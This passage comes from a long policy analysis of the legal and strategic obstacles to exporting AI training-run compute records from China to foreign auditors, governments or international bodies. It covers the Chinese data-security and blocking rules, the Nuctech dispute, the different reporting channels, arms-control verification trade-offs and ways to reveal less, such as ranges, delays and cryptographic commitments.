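Under the *standard contract* route, the exporter and the foreign recipient sign the CAC's model contract, and the exporter files it with the provincial office along with a study of the risks to the people whose information is exported. Under *certification*, an approved body examines how the exporter handles personal information. Certification became a practical alternative only when the measures governing it took effect on 1 January 2026. JETRO, the Japanese government's trade organisation, summarised the measures for companies in April.

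Sensitive personal information is information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The contact person's name and work telephone number would not normally qualify. Identity numbers may qualify, because a free-trade-zone list published by the commerce ministry treats them as sensitive in credit reporting (MOFCOM 2025).

Whether a common standard requires identity numbers could change which export rules apply. Suppose the Guizhou operator has 1,000 large customers and records five people for each: a contact, a legal representative and three owners. If it exports the names of all 5,000 people without identity numbers, it is far below the 100,000-person threshold and exempt. If it adds the identity numbers, it needs a standard contract or certification, because there is no exemption for small amounts of sensitive data. With 2,000 such customers, it would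 reach 10,000 people and need a security assessment. The assessment would also cover all the personal data it had been sending under its contract or certification, according to a CAC clarification described in MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026).

Other exemptions don't fit well. One covers exports needed for a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking, but here the customer is a company and the contact person only works for it. Another covers the management of employees. The CAC's answers of 24 July 2026, listed in Mok (2026), *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security*, clarify how companies may send staff information abroad. The Shenzhen company might use the employee exemption to send its manager's details to a foreign parent, but the Guizhou operator does not employ the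 manager.

Even a company that is exempt from these procedures has to follow the rest of the Personal Information Protection Law. Before sending personal data abroad, it must tell the people concerned who will receive the data and why, and in most cases get their separate consent. A legal duty to send the data could replace consent, but no Chinese law yet imposes one for compute. Companies that break the law risk fines. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data.

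**Critical infrastructure.** The right-hand column of the table could matter more than the thresholds. Operators of critical information infrastructure must store in China the personal information and important data that they collect or generate there. This duty moved from Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law to Article 39 in January 2026. Geopolitechs gives the example of Apple, which built a data centre in Guizhou for its Chinese users' iCloud data.

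Sector regulators decide which companies are operators of this kind and notify them, generally without publishing a list. A large cloud company or state-owned carrier could well be one. If the Guizhou operator is one, it needs a security assessment to send even one contact person's name to Singapore. This requirement allows a copy to leave China once the CAC has approved it, and applies to the chip count and the hours only if they are important data.

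### How assessments turn out

The CAC appears to approve most applications, based on official figures. According to Chik in the South China Morning Post, it approved more than 90% in 2024, and most failures occurred because the company had not obtained people's consent. Applications that involve important data fail somewhat more often. According to SESEC's translation, the CAC had completed 298 assessments by March 2025, of which 44 involved important data, and seven of those 44 failed.

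The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325 of those items, or 64%. Applications passed more often than individual items, so the CAC probably approved some applications only in part. A provider that applied to export a compute record might get permission for the hours but not the location.

These figures are a poor guide to how the CAC would treat compute records. Companies choose what to apply for, and many probably never ask to export data that they expect the CAC to refuse. The applications also concerned companies' own business needs. The CAC examines whether an export of personal information is necessary, how many people it covers, and whether the recipient needs every field. A multinational can explain why its head office needs a payroll file, but the Guizhou operator would find it harder to explain why an auditor in Singapore needs the names of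 its customers' owners when no Chinese law requires such an audit.

The CAC does not appear to publish how long assessments take, but the 2022 measures on security assessments set time limits. The provincial office has five working days to check that the papers are complete, and the national office has seven to accept the case and 45 to assess it, which the CAC may extend in complicated cases. That makes 57 working days, or about 11 weeks, before any extension. If the operator applied on the first day of the Shenzhen company's 90-day rental, it might get an answer ten days before the rental ended.

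The operator would not need a separate approval for each rental. An approval covers a continuing flow of data and lasts three years, so the operator could get one in advance for all reports of the same type to the same recipient. It would have to apply again if the purpose, the recipient or the kinds of data changed. A common standard with a fixed form and a permanent recipient would therefore suit the Chinese procedure better than occasional requests from auditors for varying kinds of data.

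### The record, field by field

The table assumes that the Guizhou operator is an ordinary company, that its customer is civilian, and that no regulator has notified the operator that any of these fields are important data.

| Field | Entry in the example | Position in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact person | The manager's name and work telephone number | Personal information; exempt below 100,000 people, but the manager must be informed and normally has to consent | An identity number, or an operator of critical infrastructure |
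| Company name | The Shenzhen company and its credit code | Exportable | A military, government or other sensitive customer |
| Chip count | 2,000 H200s | Exportable under the safe harbour, but the model is a risk if the chips are restricted | A ruling on imported chips, or a report covering much of a region's compute |
| Hours | 4.32 million accelerator-hours | Exportable | Combination with other customers' hours, or a key company's trade secrets |
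| Location | A data centre in Guizhou | The province and a published address are exportable | Unpublished sites, floor plans or security arrangements |
| Power draw | About 2.6 megawatts | An average for the rental is exportable | Detailed readings that reveal how critical infrastructure operates |
| Stated purpose | Training a language model | A general description is exportable | The client's name, technical details or military work |

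The operator could avoid the first row by leaving out the contact person. An auditor who wants to know which company trained a model needs the credit code much more than a telephone number. The beneficial owners are harder to leave out, because they are people by definition and the identification duty depends on them. A common standard could let the provider keep the owners' names in China and export only a statement that it has verified them, with the registration number of the ultimate parent company. An auditor would then have to trust the provider's check or inspect the names inside China.

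With those changes, a provider could now send a private recipient the company name, hours, province, average power and general purpose of an ordinary civilian rental. It could also send the number of chips, preferably without the chip model. The provider would need a published ruling before it could confidently export the model of restricted chips, the exact location of unpublished sites or detailed power readings. It would also need a ruling for a combined report on its large customers, because nobody can tell at what size a set of ordinary bills would become important data.

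The car industry offers a model for such a ruling. Earlier rules named types of important car data but often gave no quantities and did not link the types to particular business uses. The law firm Han Kun, in *行稳致远* (2026), explains that companies therefore struggled to export data that had little to do with national security, even for legitimate reasons. In February 2026, eight departments, including MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, published a guideline with more detailed criteria and a set of exemptions. A guideline for compute could exempt a single civilian customer's bill, set a limit for combined reports and specify whether chip models may appear in either.

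The free-trade zones might act sooner. By April 2025, Tianjin, Beijing, Hainan, Shanghai and Zhejiang had filed negative lists for 17 sectors, including cars, medicines and seeds, according to SESEC. Shanghai expanded its list in May 2026, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). If Shanghai added compute, a provider registered in the zone could export any data the list left out without any of the three procedures, though it might still have to show officials that the data was eligible. Beijing's 2026 filing guide gives district officials ten working days to review a company's papers before the city authorities examine them. The guide covers only organisations registered in Beijing's zones, and a Shanghai list would presumably have a similar limit, so the operator in Guizhou would have to wait for a national ruling or move the business that signs its contracts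 into the zone.

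## Handing records to a foreign government or an international body

The Guizhou operator can probably send the Shenzhen company's chip count to a private auditor in Singapore without asking anyone, but sending the same number to BIS in Washington would probably break Chinese law. China has separate rules for giving data to foreign authorities, and they apply even to data that passes the ordinary export test. Under these rules, the Chinese government decides whether a foreign government may see a compute record.

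### Articles 36 and 41

The broadest ban is in Article 36 of the Data Security Law. In China Daily's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the article makes the competent Chinese authorities responsible for handling data requests from foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities. It also forbids organisations and individuals in China to give those foreign authorities any data stored in China without approval. The ban has no minimum amount and is not limited to important data, so it covers even a single invoice.

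Article 36 covers any kind of case, whereas an older Chinese law on judicial assistance covers only foreign criminal proceedings, as the law firm Global Law Office (2021) points out. Early drafts of the article applied only when the foreign authority had asked for the data. The final text dropped that condition, so the ban also covers records that a provider volunteers.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information, which here means details of the contact person and the beneficial owners. The fine for breaching Article 36 can reach 5 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). For serious breaches of the personal information law, the maximum is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A provider therefore risks a much larger fine if the record names people.

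It is less clear which foreign bodies count as law enforcement. BIS employs agents who investigate export crimes, but the officials who read a training-run report might work separately from them. This distinction probably wouldn't help the operator, because the Chinese word for law enforcement also covers administrative agencies that enforce regulations. China has already invoked its data-security rules against the European Commission, which has no police. On a strict reading of Article 36, a developer in Guizhou would need approval to notify the Commission of a large training run under the EU's AI Act, though nothing indicates that Beijing has applied the article to such notices.

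A treaty secretariat that only compiled reports would probably fall outside both articles, since it would not belong to a foreign state or enforce anything. If it could inspect data centres and penalise companies, or if it passed the reports on to BIS, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that at least one of the articles applies. The treaty text should settle this question.

The ban also seems to leave a gap for copies held abroad. Once the auditor in Singapore has its own copy, the Singapore police can order the auditor to produce it. Chinese officials might still punish the operator if they thought it had sent the file abroad so that the police could get it. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) warns that the restriction could also affect private parties who collect evidence for foreign lawsuits.

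Article 36 doesn't name the office that gives approval. The Guizhou operator would probably start with MIIT, its regulator, which might consult the CAC or the Ministry of Justice.

### Secrets and espionage

The penalties are much harsher if a record is a state secret, as an army laboratory's bill may be. Article 28 of the State Secrets Law bars companies from sending secret data abroad without approval from the secrecy authorities. The people responsible for a breach can face up to seven years in prison, while managers and staff responsible for a breach of Article 36 face personal fines of at most 500,000 yuan.

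The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, applies to anyone who illegally gives a foreign organisation official secrets or other data that bears on national security and interests. A list of every large Chinese training run could count as such data even if nobody had marked it secret. Official approval would make the transfer legal, but without it, a compliance officer has little chance of knowing which transfers the law prohibits.

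Foreign auditors have reason to be careful too. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Since 2026 the State Council's Decree 834, on supply-chain security, has also prohibited some supply-chain investigations inside China without defining them, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). An auditor can probably check how many chips a customer rented safely, but may be at risk when asking how the H200s reached Guizhou.

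### Rules against foreign jurisdiction

Other Chinese rules target the foreign measure itself. The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 concern foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from dealing with companies in third countries, as Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* explains. On 2 May 2026 the ministry used these rules to forbid Chinese companies from recognising or complying with US sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

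The November 2026 rule restricts deals like the Shenzhen company's rental near Osaka, so the ministry could try to block it in the same way. That might hurt Chinese customers more than it helped them, because the Shenzhen company would lose the compute if it could not fill in the data centre's ownership form.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government punish foreigners who help with sanctions against China. In August 2026 Beijing barred six American organisations from dealings with anyone in China because it said they had supported sanctions over Xinjiang. The same day, it suspended factory inspections that American certification agencies carried out for Chinese agencies (both reported in China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026). An unrelated dispute could end audits of compute providers just as abruptly.

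The newest and strongest of these rules is the State Council's Decree 835 of April 2026, on foreign states that apply their laws improperly outside their own territory. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* contains a full translation. It works as follows:

1. The Ministry of Justice and other departments examine a foreign measure. They consider whether it violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether it harms China or Chinese companies.
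2. If they find the measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so.
3. The ministry can order a particular company to refuse. If the company disobeys, the authorities can restrict its foreign trade, its access to government contracts or its transfers of data abroad.
4. The government can also blacklist foreigners who promote the measure or take part in it, freeze their assets in China and bar them from the country.

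Customers can also go to court. If the Guizhou operator helped BIS after such a finding, the Shenzhen company could sue the operator for its losses.

A company can ask the ministry for permission to comply with the foreign measure. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) concludes from the wording that only Chinese people and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, can apply, although the ban seems to bind everyone. As of late August 2026, CMS's *State Council Decree 835* had found no public example of such permission or of an order to a particular company.

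On 17 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Justice has used the same phrase to justify findings under Decree 835. No finding against the rule appears to have followed, but one could cover data centres' ownership checks on Chinese customers.

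Decree 835 should not stop China from joining a common standard, because it concerns measures that a foreign state imposes without China's agreement. The decree mentions treaties, diplomatic channels and consultations as ways to resolve competing claims of jurisdiction. But it leaves the data-security and judicial-assistance laws in place, so the operator would need approval under Article 36 even if the Ministry of Justice had no objection to the foreign measure.

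### Companies caught between two orders

The best recent test involves Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands to find out whether Chinese subsidies were distorting competition. The Commission demanded employees' emails that the Nuctech group stored on servers in China. The demand covered 21 mailboxes, according to Nuctech's lawyers, Van Bael & Bellis (2026).

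Nuctech's European subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision and these demands, arguing that compliance would force the group to break Articles 36 and 41 and the State Secrets Law. The court's president refused in August 2024. In his order, *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), he noted that the group would break those Chinese laws only if it handed over the data without approval. Nuctech had not shown that it had asked for approval, or that the mailboxes contained state secrets. He added that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot in principle use another country's law to escape EU rules.

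Nuctech's appeal failed in March 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice treated Chinese fines as essentially financial damage and considered the risk of criminal punishment unproven. Both rulings decided only whether to suspend the Commission's demands during the main case. At a hearing in that case in April 2026, Nuctech told the judges it had handed over information "under duress" (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*). The judges had not ruled by mid-June.

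Beijing first used Decree 835 in this dispute. On 15 May 2026 the Ministry of Justice found the Commission's cross-border demands improper and forbade anyone to help with them. It did the same on 19 August for an investigation of the online retailer JD.com. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities objected to demands for extensive and unnecessary information about activities in China. CMS notes that the August finding did not dispute the EU's right to review JD.com's planned acquisition of a German retailer.

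Penalties help explain why Beijing wanted something stronger than Article 36. Under the EU's subsidy rules, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover for withholding information. A company with a turnover of $10 billion would risk a $100 million fine in Europe for withholding the information, but only about $735,000 in China under Article 36 for handing it over. Many companies would hand it over. Decree 835 makes that choice riskier, because a company that disobeys a direct order can lose much of its business in China.

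According to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash*, the findings also let Chinese companies point to an explicit government ban, but this probably won't persuade the EU courts. In earlier trade cases, when Chinese banks withheld loan records for legal reasons, the Commission used other figures that were worse for the Chinese exporters, and the courts accepted this. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) also expects the Commission to ignore the Chinese ban. A foreign government could treat missing compute records similarly, by counting any unexplained accelerators as part of a training run.

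American courts give foreign law some weight but often order disclosure anyway. In the Aérospatiale case of 1987, the Supreme Court decided that American courts could order a French aircraft maker to produce documents despite a French blocking law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had withheld records from an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks wanted the American government to request the records from China under the two countries' legal assistance agreement, but the courts thought such a request was unlikely to succeed.

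These courts sometimes defer to Chinese law. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a large antitrust judgment against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to fix prices. But that case was about the exporters' conduct, and a court may still order Chinese companies to produce documents.

A provider therefore cannot count on a foreign court to excuse it for obeying Chinese law. To keep providers out of this position, a common standard would have to commit each government to using one agreed channel to obtain records held in the other's territory. That commitment would also need some force in domestic law, or a prosecutor could ignore it.

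### Four channels

Suppose the Shenzhen company extends its rental and passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US Commerce Department is entitled to some information about the run. That information could reach the department through any of four channels.

| Channel | Approval needed in China | Who could refuse | What would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider to a foreign agency | Approval under Article 36, and under Article 41 for names; a security assessment if the ordinary export rules require one | The approving authority, the CAC or the secrecy authorities | An administrative decision for one record; preferably a treaty for regular reports |
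| Provider to a Chinese ministry, then to a foreign ministry | Clearance inside the government, with a security assessment for names | MIIT, the CAC, the secrecy authorities or the State Council | A domestic reporting duty and an agreement between governments |
| Provider to an international body | The ordinary export procedures; Article 36 approval if the body counts as law enforcement | The CAC or the secrecy authorities; Beijing could also refuse to join | A treaty, with domestic rules to carry it out |
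| National totals only | Clearance to release a new statistic | The ministry that compiles it, the secrecy authorities, or the Central Military Commission for military compute | An administrative decision, once the government collects the reports |

**Direct reports to a foreign agency** would be the fastest channel and the hardest to get approved. Article 36 does not forbid a general approval for all reports of one type, but there seems to be no published example, and the authorities could withdraw such an approval whenever relations got worse. American officials would like this channel because no Chinese ministry could edit the reports first, and Beijing would probably refuse it for the same reason.

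**Reports through a Chinese ministry** fit the law much better, because Article 36 makes the Chinese authorities responsible for handling foreign requests. But officials must keep confidential the business information they learn through their work, so MIIT would need a legal basis for passing on the Shenzhen company's report. Chinese privacy law also requires government bodies to pass a security assessment before they send personal information abroad, though a treaty can set different conditions. Leaving out the owners' names would avoid most of that problem.

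An agreement between governments could provide the legal basis for handing over records. Han Kun reads Article 36 as requiring separate approval only where no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity applies, but the sentence that contains the ban has no exception for treaties. An agreement would therefore be safer if it stated that it counts as approval for every report it covers.

The form of the agreement would depend on how much it changed Chinese law. Under Chinese treaty law, ministries can sign agreements within their own field, with the State Council's approval for important matters. A treaty that conflicts with existing statutes needs ratification by the Standing Committee of the national legislature. An agreement that used the approval procedure in Article 36 might avoid ratification, but one that let providers report to the US government without Chinese approval would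 almost certainly need it. China has already agreed to one similar exception, for American inspectors who examine Chinese auditors' files.

**An international body** could withhold company names from its members and give them only counts. A treaty could also protect its files from national court orders, which would address Beijing's worry that customer records might appear in an American export case. But the provider would probably not report to the body directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency receives its nuclear accounts from governments, not from the companies that run the plants, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for the same arrangement. The report would then still pass through MIIT, with the same risk that officials might delay or alter it.

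**National totals** could be shared without a treaty. Beijing could publish a yearly count of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP once it required those runs to be reported. Washington could not do the same at present, because no US law makes companies report their training runs.

Sharing totals is therefore the easiest first step, and an exchange between ministries is the most realistic way to share reports on individual companies. If providers reported directly, Beijing would have to give up the control it has just strengthened with Decree 835.

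### American and European limits on sending data to China

If Beijing asked for the same information about American and European customers, it would run into legal limits there too. In the EU, these limits mainly protect people. The Irish privacy regulator, which supervises TikTok for the whole EU, fined it €530 million in 2025, partly because TikTok had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China could access it. The Chinese laws behind the decision include those on intelligence and counter-espionage (Casemine). The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the data transfers to China. TikTok appealed, arguing among other things that the regulator had misread Chinese law (vLex's *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025)).

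A data centre in Frankfurt would have similar trouble justifying sending MIIT the names of its customers' owners. It could send company names and FLOP totals more easily, but would still face restrictions. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. It is debatable whether this covers a provider's own billing records. The Act allows for requests based on an international agreement, so a treaty would help here as well.

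The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops a cloud company from giving customer records to a "governmental entity" without consent or legal process, but the Act uses that term only for American authorities. Under the Act, an American provider could therefore give a customer's name and compute use to the Chinese government more freely than to the Commerce Department, though few providers would volunteer them. The contents of the customer's files have stronger protection. Because the Act restricts disclosure to American authorities, a duty to report American customers to the Commerce Department would probably need legislation.

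The Justice Department's limits on sending bulk personal data to China would be less of an obstacle. For ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to account numbers, the limits apply only to data on more than 100,000 Americans, far more people than a provider would have on file for its large customers.

The US government would find it harder to send reports abroad than to collect them. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority, and a president generally cannot override a statute by signing an agreement. To exchange company reports with MIIT, the executive branch would probably have to ask Congress to let it give Beijing information about American AI developers.

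## What a training-run report would reveal to a rival

Much of a typical training-run report is already public or easy to estimate, but the run's dates and measured size usually are not. A rival could combine these with the chip count to work out things the developer never reported, such as how well Chinese accelerators perform.

### Six fields and what they add up to

The Shenzhen company's first rental is too small to show well what a report would reveal, so suppose a developer in Wuhan trains a model on 20,000 Huawei 910C accelerators in Hohhot. Beijing passes all six fields of the developer's report to Washington.

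| Field | Entry | What Washington would learn | Could it find out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The Wuhan company | Who has the money and staff for a run of this size | Usually, unless the company is new or works for a hidden client |
| Chips | 20,000 Huawei 910Cs | That Huawei can supply this many working chips to one site | Partly, from tenders, suppliers and the press |
| Start date | 1 March | When the developer had its data and software ready | Rarely |
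| Duration | 100 days | When to expect a finished model | Rarely |
| Site | A data centre in Hohhot | Where the unfinished model is | The building, usually; what runs inside it, rarely |
| Total | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The rough scale of the model | Only as an outside estimate, often after release |

The most valuable information comes from dividing the total by the other figures. A 910C can perform about 752 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so in 100 days at top speed the cluster could have performed

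20,000 × 752 × 10¹² × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The reported total is 30% of that, which is the cluster's utilisation. Each Huawei chip therefore did about 226 trillion useful operations per second. An H200 at 40% utilisation does about 396 trillion, so it took seven Huawei chips to do the work of four H200s. American officials would find that ratio very useful in deciding how many H200s to license for sale to China. If a report a year later implied a utilisation of 40%, they would know that Chinese engineers had improved the software or the network between the chips.

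A single result could mislead a rival, because broken hardware or an unusual model also lowers utilisation. The calculation also fails if the total is estimated rather than measured. Under Avellar and Grunewald's fallback, a provider multiplies billed hours by a default utilisation, so anyone who divided the fields would only get the default back. This cruder method protects the developer better, though it will sometimes put a run on the wrong side of a threshold.

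The compute total would not reveal the model's size. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 32 trillion tokens, or one with 600 billion on about 11 trillion. Washington would know that a large model was coming and could guess from the dates that training would end around 9 June, but it would not know how good the model was.

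A few years of reports would show how well export controls were working. They might show that a growing share of large runs used Huawei chips, or that Chinese runs had stopped growing while American ones had not. Reports that listed Nvidia chips could also help investigators trace illegal shipments.

The site and dates of a training run are the most dangerous details to reveal together. A foreign intelligence service that had both would know where and when to try to steal a nearly finished model. Sabotage would achieve less, because developers regularly save copies during training and could resume from the last one.

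American reports could be just as revealing. Under the cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, a provider "knows" about a training run even if it is only aware of a high probability that one will take place, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). Some reports might therefore have been due before training began. The department's later proposal for American developers covered their plans for the next six months, with follow-up questions about how they protected finished models from theft, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The answers to those questions would help a Chinese hacker much more than a FLOP total would, so a common standard should leave them out of anything shared across borders.

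### The records behind the report

A provider has far more information than it would put in a report. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and sorted the providers' data by how close it comes to the customer's work. Providers already collect customer details, billing records, and cluster-wide readings such as power use and internal network traffic. Some also record how heavily each machine uses its accelerators and memory. Providers normally cannot inspect the customer's code and data because they design their services to prevent it.

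Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can tell roughly whether a customer is training a large model, and how much compute it is using, without looking at anything confidential. But technical readings can reveal more. The paper describes software that was trained on machine-level readings from more than 3,000 jobs and could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Other researchers classified computing jobs from their power use alone. Jobs in a commercial data centre would be more varied than those in these tests, so the accuracy would probably be lower. Even so, the hourly readings that Xiamen's platform is designed to collect could be more sensitive than all six fields of the Wuhan report.

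Heim and colleagues would leave most of the detailed records with the provider and give governments anonymous totals. A provider might report an individual customer only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would miss the large but lawful runs that a common standard is meant to reveal. A provider in the same corporate group as the developer would also have little reason to suspect it.

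### What rivals can already see

Rivals can often get the first two fields of a report from open sources. The press has named INF Tech and Tencent as customers of foreign data centres and reported the type and number of their chips. Chinese military tenders have stated cluster sizes, company records in Singapore revealed Alibaba's deposit with Megaspeed, and Shanghai publishes a list of its large computing facilities. None of these sources gives the start date, length or total FLOP of a training run.

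Satellite images can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but not what the accelerators inside are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate satellite images and open sources as useful but less robust supplements to other ways of checking an agreement. They have more confidence in intelligence agencies, which can recruit insiders and intercept communications without the other side's consent, although it is unclear how much these agencies would find.

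The US government may also see some Chinese training runs through American cloud companies. Tan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, gives this as one reason for Congress to hesitate before restricting Chinese access to those clouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect intelligence from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, but Tan points out that they have the technical means. According to Heim and colleagues, the government used the Act in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Nothing indicates how many of those, if any, belonged to AI developers.

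Tan leaves open how valuable this intelligence is. If providers cannot easily read a customer's code, as Heim and colleagues found, an agency would mostly learn who used how many chips and when, which is close to what a training-run report contains. The November 2026 rule will also reduce what the agency can see. Washington could never observe Huawei chips in Hohhot through American clouds, so a report on the Wuhan company's run would be more valuable to it than one on a Chinese company's rental from Amazon.

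The report could also help a rival judge clusters that nobody reports. Once American analysts knew how many chips were at the Hohhot site and how long they ran, they could compare these figures with satellite images and estimates of the site's power use. They could then use the comparison to estimate the computing power of similar buildings, including military ones that the standard exempts. Beijing could do the same with American sites, but it would probably gain less, because American companies and newspapers already publish more about them.

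### The trade-off in arms control

Governments have faced this problem with weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating is not worthwhile. The security requirement is that what the watching state learns must not give it such an advantage that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

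In slightly condensed notation, cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is how much better off the two sides are with the agreement than without it. G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught, k is the cost of trying, and δ (just under 1) discounts future gains. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose if succeeding or being caught ends the agreement, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

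The result is sensitive to how quickly a secret effort can succeed. Let δ = 0.99, S = 5, G = 40 and k = 0.5, which are invented values. If a secret effort has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state must catch at least 26% of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 10%, it must catch at least 67%. A developer can finish a large training run in about three months, whereas a battleship took years to build, so an agreement on compute would need close monitoring.

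The security requirement may rule out close monitoring. Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspections because spies could easily see the ships under construction. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspectors. Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded after American negotiators gave up their demand to inspect any site at any time. They proposed monitoring one factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

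*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this theory to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a set size. Like a battleship, a large cluster is slow to build and hard to hide, but it can serve a commercial developer today and an army laboratory tomorrow. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) found that agreements are harder to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and closely mixed, because inspectors then see much that is unrelated to the agreement.

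The theory applies better to checking reports than to the reports themselves. The Wuhan report would reveal some commercial and industrial secrets, but it would not let foreigners into the building. But an unchecked report gives Washington little assurance. To verify it, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and usage logs. Daley warns that these could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

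The security requirement is harder to meet for compute than for missiles. To exploit a weakness in an enemy's defences, a government had to risk a war or pay for new weapons. But if Washington learned from a report that Chinese developers still depended on a particular Nvidia chip, BIS could tighten an export rule within weeks and at little cost. Even if the United States promised not to use reports this way, China would have trouble telling whether it was keeping the promise.

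Daley adds that improvements in AI could make agreement harder. Better analysis helps detect a secret run, but it also lets a rival learn more from innocent data, including old reports it has kept. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand further access.

### Ways to reveal less

The simplest protection is to report ranges. The Wuhan entry might become 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 to 30,000 Chinese accelerators, over two to four months, somewhere in Inner Mongolia. Anyone who repeated the calculation above would get a utilisation anywhere between 4% and 100%, which is too imprecise to be useful. But ranges also make cheating harder to detect, because the company could secretly use another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same model and its total would still fall within the reported range. Ranges need no new technology, though nobody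 appears to have tested how wide they should be for compute.

Governments could also delay the details. The Chinese authorities would receive the report on time and share it six or twelve months later, when the developer had probably released the model and the site was no longer a special target. But a rival would then learn about a dangerous run too late to respond. Daley similarly says that detection provides information but no warning if it comes only after someone has trained and copied the model. A bare notice that a run above 10²⁵ FLOP had begun somewhere in China would provide some warning, with the details to follow.

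A national total hides each company's figure only if it covers enough companies. If Beijing published a total every quarter and the Wuhan run was the only one that ended between April and June, that quarter's total would be the Wuhan company's figure. Daley notes that a series of totals might also reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments. A yearly total would be safer, and the government could withhold any total that covered fewer than, say, five developers. But Washington could not check a yearly total against any particular data centre, and a single total for military compute has the same weakness.

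A neutral body could hold the full reports and tell each government only whether the other was complying. Daley proposes a secretariat that both countries govern, with rules that let the inspected side check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral monitor removes the trade-off in principle. In practice, both governments must believe that it will expose cheating and keep everything else secret, and the UN inspections in Iraq give them reason for doubt. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. A body that held every large developer's reports would also be an obvious target for both countries' spies.

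A technology company would be no more convincing in this role. Heim and colleagues recall that Microsoft proposed in 2017 making the industry a neutral "Digital Switzerland". Five years later, Microsoft was helping to defend Ukrainian government systems against Russia.

### Sealed reports

A provider can use cryptography to fix the contents of a report without showing them to anyone. It joins the report, *m*, to a long random number, *r*, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. *IMMACULATE* (2026) writes this as c = Hash(m‖r). The provider gives Washington only the code, c, which is called a commitment. Washington cannot work backwards from the code to the report, and the provider cannot later produce a different report that gives the same code. If Washington challenges the report, the provider reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can check that they produce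 c. Without the random number, a rival could hash every plausible report until one matched, because a report has so few fields.

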